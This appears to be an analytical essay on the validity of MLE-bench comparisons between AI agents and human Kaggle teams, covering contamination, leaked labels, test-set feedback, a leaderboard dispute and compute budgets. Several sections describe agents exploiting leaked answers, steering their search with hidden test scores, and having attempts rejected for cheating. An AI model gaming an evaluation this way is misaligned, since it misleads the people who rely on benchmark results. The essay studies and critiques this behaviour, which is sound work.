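The same researchers also argue that a model that had memorised complete solutions could write one out in a single reply. Single replies scored well below sessions in which the model could run and correct its code. This is good evidence against the model recalling whole working programs, but weak evidence against it remembering a winning strategy, because it would still have to write and debug the code.

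*MLE-STAR* (2025) checked for copied ideas rather than copied code. It used a language model to compare an agent's final solutions with 25 forum discussions from seven contests, and the model judged the solutions sufficiently novel in all 75 pairs. This is mildly reassuring, but a solution can differ from a post in most respects and still take its decisive idea from it. The model also needs to be tested on known copies, because it found no matches here and may be unable to detect them.

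Bhushan and colleagues (August 2026) rated solutions from 0 to 4 for novelty relative to the contest's public notebooks. GPT-5 in AIDE averaged 1.42, while gold-medal notebooks that people submitted after the contest averaged 0.74. Widespread copying would have given GPT-5 a low score. However, only 21% of its runs reached medal level, and the average over all runs doesn't show how original the successful ones were. The comparison also covered only notebooks, so an idea that a winner described only in a forum post could count as new.

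Outside Kaggle, recent evidence of contamination is much stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports tests of four public base models on 20 standard benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other test questions, with the correct answers, that were not in the prompt. The table shows how much of three test sets each model reproduced, and its average score across the 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every reproduced example as wrong.

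| Base model | HumanEval (coding) | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

None of the 20 benchmarks comes from Kaggle, and short questions are easier to memorise than large tables of labels. But models differ so much that a clean result for one is weak evidence that another is clean. Exposure can also change between versions of a model. In the same paper's tests on coding tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated hidden grading rules in nine of 63 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so in one. The Kaggle tests described above don't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6-sol, the models used to reach the 78.2% medal rate.

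Another experiment in that paper suggests a better test for MLE-bench. Two models attempted 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had altered, and scored 13 and 16 percentage points lower than on the originals. A Kaggle version would change the data or the target so that the published winning method no longer works, then check whether the agent notices. The altered task might simply be harder, so the experiment would need a control, such as people who had never seen either version.

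Contamination matters less for comparisons between agents that use the same model. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) compares its own agent with AIDE on 16 old tabular contests, using the same DeepSeek model for both and submitting the results to Kaggle. Its agent beat 71.1% of human teams on average, and AIDE beat 57.6%. The model's exposure to past solutions could have raised both figures, so the comparison with people is more doubtful than the gap between the agents.

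Their experiment also tested AutoGluon, which builds and combines standard models automatically, and it beat 57.9% of the teams. AutoGluon had no exposure to forum posts through a language model, so beating more than half of an old field doesn't require contamination, at least on tabular data. Medal thresholds are much higher, though.

### Training on old contests deliberately

Some developers now use Kaggle contests to train models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a program that collects Kaggle contests and converts them into tasks in MLE-bench's format. Records of agents working on these tasks go into the models' training data.

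Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and high scores strengthen the behaviour that led to them. They used 45 old contests, 18 of which are in MLE-bench. They tested the agents on other contests, so the overlap doesn't undermine their results. But if someone ran such an agent on MLE-bench, part of its medal rate would reflect having trained on some of the same contests.

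Yang and colleagues took their contests from MLE-Dojo rather than directly from MLE-bench, partly because of contamination. But they describe MLE-Dojo as a superset of MLE-bench's contests, so the switch does little about solutions that a model read in earlier training. *MLExpert* (2026) uses a pipeline that is more careful about overlap, starting from 11,649 Kaggle contest records and screening them against a list of existing tasks to exclude.

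### Looking up solutions during a run

An agent can also find solutions while it works, which is easier to control than what its model learned in training. MLE-bench's instructions forbid agents from viewing other people's solutions, but only those "to this competition". Chan and colleagues ask developers to report whether an agent had internet access and whether its prompts included solutions to any Kaggle contest. In effect, an agent may use solutions to other contests if its developers disclose this.

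Several agents are built to look up published material. The agent in *MLE-STAR* searches the web for strong models before it writes its first solution. Luo and colleagues gave their agent a knowledge base of recent research papers and 3,237 forum posts. Before each contest, it removes posts about that contest, then retrieves advice on similar problems.

Running on DeepSeek-V3, the agent beat an average of 41% of human entrants with the knowledge base and 33% without it. The gain, averaged over three runs, was 11 percentage points on easy contests, 12 on medium ones and two on hard ones. If posts about other contests help this much, posts about the contest itself might help more, although newer models may already have learned much of what the knowledge base contains.

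Serious Kaggle entrants study the winning solutions to similar past contests, so it isn't obviously unfair for an agent to do the same. Human entrants can also use the notebooks and discussions that other teams post during the contest, which an offline agent lacks. But human entrants can't read the winners' write-ups of the contest they are in.

Removing posts about the same contest therefore deals with the most serious problem, but it doesn't put the agent in a human entrant's position. Organisers often repeat a contest with new data. MLE-bench, for example, includes the 2020, 2021 and 2022 contests on identifying plant specimens. If the knowledge base covers all three, an agent attempting the 2020 contest can read how people won the next two, which no entrant in 2020 could have done. A fairer filter would remove everything published after the contest closed, but nobody can apply it to what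 a model has already learned.

### Contests newer than the model

Another remedy is to choose contests that began after the model's training data ends. Chan and colleagues suggested regularly adding new contests to MLE-bench, but the benchmark still consists of the original 75 contests. Yang and colleagues write that it has not been actively maintained.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tried this approach in March with four tabular-data contests, the earliest from late October 2025. All ten models have stated training cutoffs of June 2025 or earlier, and they had no internet access during the runs. Each model had 4, 10 or 20 minutes per contest and needed five successful runs at every setting.

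A model may have seen winning solutions published after its training cutoff. The cutoff usually describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that developers may use newer material in later stages, so a model could have seen anything published before its release. Five of Pinchuk's ten models came out in December 2025, after the first contest had begun. One of the four contests, from Kaggle's Playground series for January 2026, is newer than all ten models. MiniMax-M2.1, the best model overall, also came first in that contest, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on leaked solutions.

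TML-bench gives up the comparison with people. It takes each model's median result v in a contest, reversing the sign where lower is better, and rescales it against the other models:

score = (v − v_worst) / (v_best − v_worst)

The best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however good or bad they are by human standards. The formula can also magnify trivial differences. In one contest with a 20-minute limit, many models had median errors within a few ten-thousandths of 0.0562, but the scores still ranged from 0 to 1.

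Pinchuk could have compared the models' results with the contests' leaderboards, but the medals would have meant little. Two of the four contests are Playground contests, which don't award medals, and the other two appear to be small contests of the kind that MLE-bench leaves out. As is usual with new test sets, there are also too few contests for a reliable medal rate, and each one stops being a safe test once developers release models trained after it.

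*ML2B* (2025) relies on contests being obscure rather than recent. Ten of its 35 contests are finished ones from university courses or small organisations, with no public solution code or forum discussion. A model is unlikely to have seen their solutions, but beating a university class is a much weaker result than winning a medal in a major contest. This trade-off is hard to avoid with finished contests because the large, skilled fields that make a medal impressive also produce most of the public notebooks and write-ups. Contests that are still running avoid it because they have human competitors but no published winning solution yet.

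## Can the test answers or the test score reach the agent during a run?

Both can reach the agent. In four of MLE-bench's 75 contests, the files given to the agent contain the test answers or information that makes them easy to work out, which is called label leakage. Some developers have also used the official test score to guide their agent's search or decide when to stop it, which is called test-set feedback. An agent that uses leaked labels may not need a good model, while one that gets feedback still has to build models but can choose among them using scores that human teams saw only after the deadline.

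MLE-bench's design makes it hard to keep the test answers and the test score from the agent. Kaggle stores test answers on its own computers, but anyone who runs MLE-bench has the answers and the grading program on their own machine. One command prints an entry's score, the medal thresholds and the medal the entry would earn, and MLE-bench relies on developers to keep that output away from the agent.

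### Answers left in the files

The maintainers list these four leaks among the benchmark's known faults:

| Contest | Task | Where the leak is | Score it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Acts of Pizza | Predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed | A column of the data | Perfect |
| Smartphone positioning, 2022 | Locate a phone from satellite signals | Files supplied with the test data | Perfect |
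| HuBMAP | Outline the kidney's filtering units | Files supplied with the test data | Close to perfect |
| Gesture recognition | Identify the gestures in a recording | Files supplied with the test data | Perfect, if the agent copies the labels |

A score this high would normally earn gold. The four contests make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so leaks can add at most 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate, and less if the agent would have won some of these medals anyway. MLE-bench Lite includes only the pizza contest, so leaks can add at most 4.5 points there. That is small compared with a medal rate of 78.2%, but larger than the 2.2-point gap between the two best results of autumn 2026.

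An agent can also use a leak without anyone intending it. In the pizza contest, a model trained on every column may rely heavily on one that predicts the outcome very well. The agent would still have trained a model to make its predictions, as the rules require. In the other three contests, the agent would have to open the files and use what it found, as some human entrants did with leaks in original contests.

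Results from August 2026 suggest that strong agents don't always copy the test answers. Li, Murtadha and colleagues list scores for their own system, Praxist, and for Claude Code that don't look copied. In HuBMAP, the two scored 0.9488 and 0.9487, where 1 is perfect. In the smartphone contest, their errors were 4.5 and 6.3 metres.

However, after a check for severe cheating, Claude Code has no accepted score in five contests. Two of these, the pizza and gesture contests, are among the four with leaks. Five contests picked at random from the 75 would include at least two of those four only about 2% of the time. The paper doesn't give a reason for each missing score, but leaks probably explain some of them.

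The maintainers had listed the gesture leak by October 2025. As with the missing molecular structures, they postponed the repairs to protect results already on the leaderboard. They plan to release all the repairs in a second version of MLE-bench and add a leaderboard column showing which version each entry used. Until then, developers must include the faulty contests in their overall scores. The second version doesn't seem to have appeared. Brilliantov and colleagues were still using their own repaired files in October 2026.

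Waiting keeps the rules the same for every entry, but the entries still aren't fully comparable, because one agent may have found a leak that another missed, and the medal rate doesn't show which agents did. The comparison with people is less reliable still, because a gold medal won by copying answers is no evidence that an agent can match a winning human team.

### Why choosing by test score inflates the result

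Suppose an agent builds 100 models, all with a true accuracy of 0.90, and scores each on 366 test cases. The standard error of each score is about 0.016, as in the earlier example based on the APTOS split. Some models will score above 0.90 by luck, and choosing the highest score means choosing one of the luckiest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's score is too high on average by

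excess = σ × m(N)

Here σ is the standard error and m(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, m is about 2.51, so the excess is 0.016 × 2.51, or about 0.040. The chosen model appears 94% accurate, but on new cases it would be 90% accurate, like the others.

In practice, the errors aren't independent, because an agent scores all its models on the same cases and the models tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If the errors of any two models have correlation r, the excess becomes

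excess = σ × m(N) × √(1 − r)

Suppose that for any two models, one is right and the other wrong on 4% of cases. The correlation is then about 0.78, and the excess for 100 models falls to 0.019.

| Models to choose from | Excess with independent errors | Excess with correlation 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.024 |

Even the smaller figures can matter for medals. In the plant disease contest, only about 0.005 separated bronze from gold, although that contest used ROC-AUC rather than accuracy.

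Real candidates also differ in quality, so choosing by test score finds some better models, and part of the gain would remain on new data. But human teams had to choose their final entries without seeing the private scores, and often chose wrongly. An agent that chooses by test score avoids those mistakes and also benefits from luck.

Telling the agent only whether it has won a medal can have a similar effect. A model whose true accuracy is one percentage point below the bronze threshold has about a 1 in 4 chance of a medal on 366 cases. If an agent produces ten such models and stops as soon as one wins a medal, its chance rises to about 95% with independent errors, or roughly 54% with the correlation above. The agent's medal rate is then closer to pass@10 than to the rate for a single attempt.

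### What repeated scoring can do

The calculation above assumes that the agent builds all its models first and then chooses among them. An agent can gain more by using each score to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem for Kaggle's public leaderboard.

An entrant with no useful model can climb a leaderboard by submitting k random guesses at a list of yes-or-no answers, keeping those that score at least as well as chance, and combining them by majority vote. Each guess kept tends to agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With n answers behind the leaderboard, the final entry's apparent advantage over chance grows in proportion to √(k/n), although its accuracy on any other data is still 50%.

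In the simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 answers determined the public score. Random variation in such a score is on the order of 1/√4,000, or about 0.016, but Kaggle reported scores to the nearest 0.00001, which was more than precise enough for the attack.

One remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. This limits the largest possible error to growing with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Under Kaggle's method, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions could multiply the bias from this attack by ten. Choosing the best of 10,000 fixed models instead of 100 multiplies the bias from selection by only about 1.5.

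This is a worst case, and ordinary entrants don't submit random guesses. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle. The scores of the 50 best submissions were highly correlated, apparently because they failed on many of the same photographs. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the other top ten submissions differed significantly from the first.

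An agent that makes sensible changes to a model is probably closer to these entrants than to the attacker. But the teams in the photo contest averaged about nine submissions, while an agent's search can produce hundreds of candidates. The teams also got feedback on one part of the test data and were ranked on another. On MLE-bench, an agent with test-set feedback is ranked on the same cases that gave it feedback, so its medal isn't corrected for overfitting.

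### The dispute over the leaderboard

Developers submit results to MLE-bench's leaderboard through GitHub, where anyone can comment. In February 2026, hundredwz submitted an agent with a medal rate of 62.7% (*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, 2026). Another user objected that the published code scored every candidate against the test answers and used the scores to direct the search. The user said the LoongFlow team had already acknowledged this elsewhere.

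An agent that discards any change that does badly on the test set can still overfit to that test set, and the leaderboard would not show it. The objector was wrong to argue that discarding these changes would prevent overfitting, but the main objection still holds, because no human entrant could choose changes by their test-set results.

A maintainer replied that developers didn't have to publish their code or full methods, and accepted the entry on 20 February. The maintainers then marked LoongFlow and another agent, Disarray, in a column headed "Known Leakage". The label didn't distinguish feedback from the grader, which both entries involved, from answers left in the files. The maintainers soon moved both entries to a separate table.

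In March, a user opened an issue on GitHub arguing that this treatment was inconsistent. The user had gone through the published code and papers for every entry they could find, and reported that other agents on the main table also used test results:

| Agent | Medal rate | Use of test results, according to the issue | Table | What its developers had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | Unclear, because the code isn't public | Separate | That it used test-set feedback |
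| LoongFlow | 62.7% | The score guides the search and can stop it | Separate | Its code, which shows the feedback |
| FM-Agent (three entries) | 43.6%, 59.6% and 64.4% | The score and medal guide the search | Main | That it used only validation data |
| KAPSO | 50.7% | Any medal stops the run | Main | That a medal stops the run |

The evidence on FM-Agent, which Baidu AI Cloud built, is the most serious because it conflicts with the developers' account. The published code rated each candidate by

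fitness = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) + b

where s is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and b is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term lies between 0 and 1, so a candidate with a medal ranks above one without. The search then favours candidates with high fitness.

The FM-Agent team had written, when submitting one of its entries, that feedback came only from a separate validation set. The code in question was an example for a single contest, so it doesn't prove that the submitted runs worked the same way. But the issue's author found no code for scoring on validation data anywhere in the project's history. The team emptied the code repository on 15 March and, by the time of the issue, had published nothing to support its account. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search guided by evaluators designed for each field, but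 its section on MLE-bench doesn't specify which data supplied the fitness score.

The KAPSO paper discloses that a run stops early if MLE-bench's grader awards it any medal. This tells the agent less than a score would, but stopping this way can still raise the medal rate considerably, as the calculation above shows.

The issue also reports that, of the 28 entries on the main table, 15 had published a complete implementation, eight had published part of one, and five had published neither code nor a technical report. The maintainers treated entries that outsiders could not check as compliant, so a team could improve its chances of staying on the main table by disclosing less.

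In another submission, *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung entered Cobra Agent for the company Dalpha. A reviewer noticed that the agent's format check ran the full grading command, which prints the score and medal, instead of the official checker, which returns neither. BenMyoung replied that the program discarded this output and told the agent only whether the file was valid. Some runs used the check five times or fewer, and others used it more than 20 times. The code that runs the command isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm what reached the agent.

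Dalpha had also logged the command's output and used it for debugging early in development. Developers who see test results, revise their agent and run it again on the same contests can tune it to the benchmark, even though the agent never sees a score. MLE-bench has seven practice contests for testing and revising agents, but nothing stops developers from using the other 75.

Cobra's result in AI4Code, a contest to restore the order of the cells in a programming notebook, added to the suspicion. Cobra scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the 0.853 required for bronze, while no other agent on the leaderboard had exceeded 0.836. Another commenter found six design choices that matched the winning solution from 2022. The commenter acknowledged that a model could plausibly have reproduced them from its training data, and asked whether the developers had given the agent prompts, background knowledge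 or solution templates for specific contests. Claude Code later reached 0.861, so Cobra may simply have been the first agent to reach that level. The score alone can't distinguish good engineering from a remembered solution or test-set feedback, but a full log of the run would help.

The maintainers paused new submissions on 24 April 2026. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), which submitted another agent in May, acknowledged the pause. Dalpha was waiting for new criteria when the pause began, and none seem to have been published since. Many later results come from papers, in which developers check their own results.

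### How one team audited itself

Li, Murtadha and colleagues, who developed Praxist, checked their results in unusual detail. Praxist builds new attempts on earlier ones, so an attempt that breaks the rules can pass its advantage on to everything derived from it. They therefore excluded the offending attempts and all attempts derived from them. They rejected 90,423 attempts, 85,960 for breaking their integrity policy and 4,463 as invalid.

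In nine contests, the previous best attempt came from an excluded line, so the researchers replaced it with a clean one. The replacements still won gold in five contests, but fell to silver in two and won no medal in the other two. Without the exclusions, Praxist would have had 62 medals (82.7%) instead of 60 (80.0%). The researchers also reviewed the results in six other contests, including the smartphone contest with the leak, and cleared them.

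The audit removed tainted attempts, but the developers still chose among the clean ones by official test score. The rejected attempts alone average about 1,200 per contest, so the number of clean ones may also have been large. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, and this kind of audit can't remove that inflation.

The comparison with Claude Code is also uneven. Praxist got a replacement whenever the developers excluded its best attempt, while Claude Code's five missing scores counted as no medal. Claude Code won 55 medals to Praxist's 60, so the two would have tied if Claude Code had won medals in those five contests with clean entries.

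### Separate tables or disclosure columns

During the dispute, LoongFlow's critic wanted a separate table for agents that use test-set feedback. The person who wrote the March issue wanted to keep every entry in one table, with columns for feedback, hardware and outside knowledge.

The case for separate tables is that feedback changes what a medal rate measures. The issue's author pointed out that no experiment had shown feedback to matter more than hardware, which also varied widely between entries. This is true, but a faster processor can help an agent build a better model, whereas feedback can raise a model's score without making it more accurate on new data. A reader who looks only at the ranking would miss that difference, even if a column recorded which entries had feedback.

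The case for columns is that separation works only if someone checks every entry. In 2026, separation mostly penalised teams that had been open about their methods. Columns reduce that penalty and can show "unknown" where evidence is missing. But they still depend largely on what developers report, and most people who quote a result will quote the medal rate without the columns.

Orze's submission shows that a statement about test feedback doesn't guarantee that the reported score covers the right contests. warlockee declared that no test signals had reached the agent, published the code and reported medals in 20 of 22 contests on MLE-bench Lite (90.9%). But the list omits the New York taxi contest, where the grader had returned no medal, and includes Spaceship Titanic, which isn't part of the Lite set. On the official 22 contests, the same results give 19 medals (86.4%). Anyone could find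 the discrepancy by comparing the two lists.

A better arrangement would combine the proposals by keeping one table with full disclosure but ranking only the entries that outsiders have been able to check and that used no test results. By the issue's count, at most 15 of the 28 entries on the main table in March would have qualified. Ideally, the maintainers would also run the agents themselves, with the answers on a separate machine, though this would be expensive for 75 contests at up to 24 hours each. Agents that need feedback could get it from one part of the test set and their medals from the rest, as human teams did, but many of the new test sets are already too small to divide.

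## Is a day of machine time comparable to months of human effort?

It depends on whether you compare time, computing power or money. In a 13-week contest, a human team has 91 times as many days as an agent with a 24-hour limit, and it can get hundreds of scores along the way while the agent gets none. But some agents use more computing power in one day than many teams probably use in a whole contest, and a run can cost less than paying an engineer for two hours. Extra hardware and repeated attempts can be reasons to discount a retroactive medal, but the shortage of time is not, because it puts the agent at a disadvantage.

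### The two budgets

| | Human team | Agent in MLE-bench's standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | 24 hours |
| Hardware | Anything from Kaggle's free 16 GB graphics processor (GPU) upward | 36 processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one 24 GB GPU |
| Scored feedback | Often up to five submissions a day | None, only a format check |
| Rivals' work | Forum posts and public notebooks | None |
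| Entries that count | Normally two | One |

Most human teams make far fewer submissions than they are allowed. By July 2026, Kaggle's public archive held 18.7 million submissions and 9.3 million teams, or about two submissions per team, according to *Stranded Credentials* (2026), a study of online reputation. The average includes many people who tried a contest briefly and left, so medal winners probably submitted far more. Some submissions also provide no feedback. In code contests, where Kaggle runs the entrant's program, 11 to 22% of entries made before the deadline since May 2019 have failed to produce a score.

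### OpenAI's experiments with time and hardware

In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, running in AIDE, would win more medals if they raised its time limit from 24 hours to 100 and its limit on scripts from 500 to 5,000. They graded the agent's preferred script every hour. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. The count sometimes fell because AIDE swapped a medal-winning script for one it wrongly judged to be better.

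Adding GPUs made no clear difference to the medal rate, which was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, with standard errors of 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

The agents in these results were weak. They rarely considered how long their code would take, and some runs ended early because a command overloaded the machine's memory or disk. Such agents can't do much with a better machine, so we can learn little from the experiment about stronger ones.

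### One attempt or eight

Extra attempts helped much more, doubling o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. A small example shows how the pass@k formula behaves. Suppose an agent attempts a contest four times and wins a medal once. There are six ways to choose two of the four attempts, and three of them leave out the winning one, so

pass@2 = 1 − C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 1 − 3/6 = 50%

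For a single attempt, the figure is 25%.

If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal on every attempt in every contest, it would win at least one medal in eight attempts about 77% of the time (1 − 0.831⁸). The actual figure was less than half of that, because the agent won medals often in some contests and almost never in others. More attempts help mainly in contests where an agent already wins a medal occasionally.

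Pass@8 isn't one entrant's result, because you can only tell which of the eight entries earned the medal by looking at the hidden test scores. Human teams have a smaller version of this advantage, since Kaggle normally counts the better of two entries, but they have to pick those two before seeing the hidden scores.

It would be fair for an agent to make eight attempts if it then chose one by itself. Brilliantov and colleagues measured how much worse an agent does when it has to choose. On 29 contests, they filled 24 hours with independent attempts of up to six hours each. The entry with the best validation score beat 64.2% of human entries on average, while the one with the best hidden test score beat 71.0%. Each attempt sets aside its own validation data, which makes their validation scores hard to compare and may explain part of this gap.

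In another experiment, three copies of an agent ran side by side on one machine in 14 contests. Their medal rate was 52.4%, compared with 55.7% for a single copy, a difference well within the noise. When the copies could message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%. Human teams benefit from reading each other's notebooks, but the copies evidently gained nothing from each other.

### How later entries differ

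OpenAI recommends the standard machine and time limit but doesn't require them. By March 2026, entries on the benchmark's leaderboard had run for 12 to 36 hours per contest, on hardware ranging from one V100, a GPU from 2017, to two H100s, which are several times faster. Some used one language model, while Disarray used four. *Operand Quant* (2025) describes one of the few later entries that used exactly the standard set-up.

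| Agent | Date | Medal rate | Hours | Processor cores | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | July 2025 | 34.2% | 36 | 24 | One A100 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | September 2025 | 35.1% | 12 | 12 | One V100 |
| Operand Quant | October 2025 | 39.6% | 24 | 36 | One A10 |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 61.3% | 12 | 21 | One H200 |
| MARS+, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 62.7% | 24 | 48 | Two H100s |

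Resources don't predict the ranking well. Neo had a faster GPU than R&D-Agent and three times as long to run, but its medal rate was slightly lower. MLEvolve and MARS+ used the same language model and finished one contest apart, although MARS+ had four times as many GPU-hours. The table can't isolate the effect of hardware because these agents differ in many other ways. It also shows that "24 hours" can mean very different amounts of computation.

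The time limits also exclude preparation, for both agents and humans. ML-Master 2.0 built up a store of experience on 407 other Kaggle contests before it got 24 hours for each scored contest, according to *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026). *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals in 17 of the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite (77.3%) with a 12-hour limit, but that total comes from a multi-phase campaign in which the agent accumulated reusable skills. Human entrants bring years of practice that isn't counted either, so preparation isn't unfair in itself.

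### What more time does for current agents

The agents of 2026 make most of their progress in the first few hours, and a second or third day adds a few points. Brilliantov and colleagues followed four agents, all running on the model GLM 5.2, through 30 contests. Their results improved quickly, then levelled off after about five to ten hours. Later gains came mostly in occasional jumps, when an agent found a better entry.

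An agent's result partway through a long run doesn't show what it would achieve in a shorter one. When the same researchers gave one agent several time limits, it did better with longer ones, but its results at any given hour also depended on the limit, apparently because it planned around the time available. Agents also need help keeping track of that time. In 29 contests, removing a tool that reports the remaining time and the state of the hardware cut the medal rate from 62.1% to 50.6%.

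*ScienceFlow* reports that its agent had produced a medal-winning entry in 35 of the 75 contests after four hours and in 54 after 24 hours, pooling three runs. In four contests, the first medal took more than 22 hours on average, so a longer limit would probably have produced medals in a few more. These counts were made in hindsight from official grades, and an agent that had to stop after four hours might have submitted a different file.

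The same paper gives a medal rate of 63.6% with at most one GPU per contest, compared with 70.2% with up to two. The lower figure appears to come from a recount of the original runs that treats every medal won with two GPUs as lost. The agent might have won some of those medals with one GPU, so 63.6% is probably too low.

More hardware can also substitute for time. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on eight H200 GPUs at once. Across 30 contests, it beat an average of 81.5% of human entries after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. It had passed the strongest earlier agents after 24 GPU-hours, or three hours on eight GPUs.

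Other results fit this pattern only loosely. Doubling the limit to 48 hours added about five points for the best agent of November 2026, but the October system had done even better in six hours. Pinchuk tested much shorter limits and found that ten models did better on average with 20 minutes than with four. However, the median result held steady or improved with each increase in the limit in only 23 of the 40 combinations of model and contest, and the 20-minute runs also used different instructions.

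### Choosing a unit

Human teams have far more elapsed time than an agent, but they work on the contest for only part of it, and Kaggle doesn't record how many hours they spend. A team that spends five hours a week on a 13-week contest works 65 hours, less than three times an agent's 24.

Either the agent or the human team can have more computing time. A standard agent gets 24 GPU-hours, while a team that uses one GPU for ten hours a week over 13 weeks gets 130. The agent with eight GPUs gets 192 in a day. Nobody has a record of what the human teams used, and GPU-hours are a crude measure because GPUs differ in speed and often stand idle. In the 54 contests for which *ScienceFlow* has full records, the agent's GPUs ran at 27.5% of capacity on average.

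A day-long agent run probably costs far less than months of human work. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that one 24-hour run of their agent costs about $12 for the language model and $24 to $85 for the GPU. That total, $36 to $97, would pay an engineer earning $50 an hour for less than two hours. The contests in MLE-bench offered about $26,000 in prizes on average. The agent's cost depends heavily on the model, though. In one contest on tabular data, *ScienceFlow* reports model costs of $5.81 per run with GLM-5.1 and about ten cents with a DeepSeek model. GLM-5.1 scored higher, 0.9947 against 0.9882.

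Running the whole benchmark still takes a lot of compute. One pass takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, and with o1-preview it also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. The usual three passes take up to 5,400 GPU-hours, and OpenAI's 16 passes with o1-preview took up to 28,800. This helps explain why so few teams rerun each other's agents on equal hardware.

The number of experiments is harder to compare. AIDE could write up to 500 scripts in a day, but on the heaviest contests an agent that waits for each result can test only about one to 20 candidates, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues. Human teams run most of their experiments on their own machines and leave no record of them.

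Bhushan and colleagues compared people and agents step by step in seven contests. The agents had eight hours and at most ten episodes, each running from a new plan to a valid score. The five to twelve people in each contest had each made at least eight submissions over at least 60% of the contest. Both groups improved as they went, but the agents switched sooner from trying new approaches to refining old ones. A person may have spent a week reading and thinking between two submissions, so equal numbers of steps don't mean equal effort.

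Human teams clearly got more scored feedback than agents do, and that feedback was useful. *Kaggle Chronicles* compares the public and private scores of submitted notebooks and finds that the two generally moved together over a contest, though with a lot of variation. Agents that see hidden test scores have the advantage instead.

The right unit for comparing effort depends on the question. A company deciding whether to use an agent or hire a team would care about money and elapsed time, and a medal-winning agent is cheaper and faster. Someone asking whether agents are as skilled as the people on the leaderboard would want both to get the same feedback and run a similar number of experiments, but no published comparison seems to do this.

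### How quickly human scores rose

Another approach is to compare the agent with what people had achieved after the same amount of time. The most detailed record comes from Predicting Molecular Properties, the contest on magnetic coupling between atoms. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) traces its leading score over 13 weeks. The leader's accuracy improved about 12-fold in the first week and about fourfold in the next 12. This curve fits the record well:

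score(t) = 2.11 e^(−t/50.0) + 2.97 e^(−t/1.29) − 3.59

Here t is the time in days, and a lower score is better. The curve gives about −0.15 after one day, −1.74 after a week and −3.25 at the end. The score is the logarithm of an error, so the leader's error after one day was about 22 times (e^3.1) the final best. An agent with 24 hours is therefore compared with much better scores on the frozen leaderboard than it would have been on the contest's second day.

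MLE-bench's files for this contest lack the structures of the test molecules. *ScienceFlow*'s agent averaged 0.68, worse than the human leader's score after one day, but the human teams had those structures. The contest would suit an equal-time comparison if a current agent were run on repaired files.

The curve also follows whoever was leading, so it shows the progress of the whole field rather than of any single team. Many teams had help from other competitors. The best public notebook trailed the leader by about 1.5 points throughout, with an error roughly 4.5 times as large. Late in the contest, a newcomer could copy a notebook and start from a much better score than the leader had after one day.

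Scores don't rise the same way in every contest. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a contest outside Kaggle in which teams built AI agents for industrial work. On the planning task, most teams came within five points of their final best in the first two weeks, while one kept improving until the last days. When most teams in a contest stop improving early, the extra months give human teams less of an advantage over an agent.

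Kaggle's archive would allow a broader comparison, since it holds dated submissions and their private scores. A researcher could find the day a human team first matched the agent's score in each contest. That would be more informative than ranking the agent against first-day teams, since few serious entrants may have submitted by then. The agent's scores would have to come from late submissions, so that agent and humans were scored on the same test data. Nobody appears to have done this for the contests in MLE-bench.

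## How much of a medal is owed to tools that came after the contest?

Newer tools probably account for a lot of a medal in some of the oldest contests, and much less in those that closed from about 2019 onwards. The human teams on a frozen leaderboard had only the software and pretrained models of their day, while an agent can use what people have published since. This advantage is hard to measure because the oldest contests in MLE-bench also tend to be the easiest, and their solutions have been public the longest.

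### What has changed since the early 2010s

The oldest contests in MLE-bench closed in 2012 and 2013. Several tools that entrants now take for granted came later:

| Tool | Public since | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2014 | Accurate models for tabular data, built by adding up many small decision trees |
| LightGBM | 2016 | The same approach, usually faster |
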